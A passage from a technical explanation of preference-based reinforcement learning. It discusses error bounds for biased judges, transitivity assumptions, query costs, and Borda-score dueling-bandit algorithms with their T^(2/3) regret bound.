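If the deviation stays at 0.1 per episode, ω grows in proportion to K and the average loss never shrinks. The bound is therefore useful when errors are occasional or fading, but not when a judge's answers follow a different model throughout. When the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, the bound has another term that grows with √K and doesn't fall with more sources. The agent also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

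A misfit confined to a rare pair adds little to ω. If the pair occurs in one episode out of 400 and the answers are off by 0.3 each time, ω is only 7.5 after 10,000 episodes. But ω has to hold for every policy the agent might follow, so it stays small only if the pair is rare under all of them.

To limit the damage from bias, the algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the earlier data left its outcome very uncertain, since a biased answer would then have the most influence. These comparisons tend to involve unfamiliar trajectories, so the algorithm also learns less from the few answers it gets about rare pairs.

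### Keeping less of the model, or none

A weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, can still support some inference. If it holds and the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.80 each, then the judge prefers A to C with probability at least 0.80. This lower bound is correct for the judge with flipped answers, whose true probability is 0.89, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.94. The bound fails for the cycle, where it would put the probability of preferring A to C at 0.6 or more.

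Without an assumption linking comparisons, each pair has its own unknown probability, and answers about other pairs give no information about A and C. For the health programme's 300 calls, estimating each of the 44,850 probabilities with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 answers per pair, or about 4.5 million in total. If each call has a single reward and the rewards are similar, about 30,000 answers give the same accuracy. Predicting every comparison without assuming such a reward therefore takes about 150 times as many queries.

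*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* needs far fewer answers because it sets a weaker goal. Its algorithms estimate each action's Borda score, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the actions in the same state. This score is defined for any preferences, even if they change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In the cycle, all three options score 0.5. With 300 options, roughly 15,000 answers about random pairs would give every score a standard error of about 0.05.

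Borda scores can't fill in missing comparisons. If nobody has compared A with C, A's score in the cycle could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.70. Borda scores can also contradict a direct preference. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and loses to C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. B then scores higher than A, although the judge prefers A to B. Adding or removing a poor option can change which of the others ranks first, because the scores depend on which actions are available.

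To estimate the scores, the algorithms compare two randomly chosen actions on a fixed fraction ρ of visits to each state. One such comparison gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the scores of all the actions there. If the fraction is small, the estimates are poor; if it is large, the agent often takes bad actions. Over T episodes, the random comparisons cost about ρT and the errors in the scores cost about √(T/ρ), leaving out other factors. The two are equal when ρ is T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). The full bound, with H steps, S states and K actions per state, is

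(H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors when T is large. Cutting the average regret by a factor of ten therefore takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times for the √T rate that algorithms with an underlying reward can reach. Part of the cost arises because the comparisons that reveal the best action can also lead the agent into worse states for the rest of the episode.

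With a million visits to one state, ρ would be about 0.01, which means 10,000 random comparisons. If the state has ten actions, each takes part in about 1,900 of them, even if it has already proved to be bad. Every action in that state gets compared, but the agent can't use what it knows about other actions to avoid trying a harmful one.
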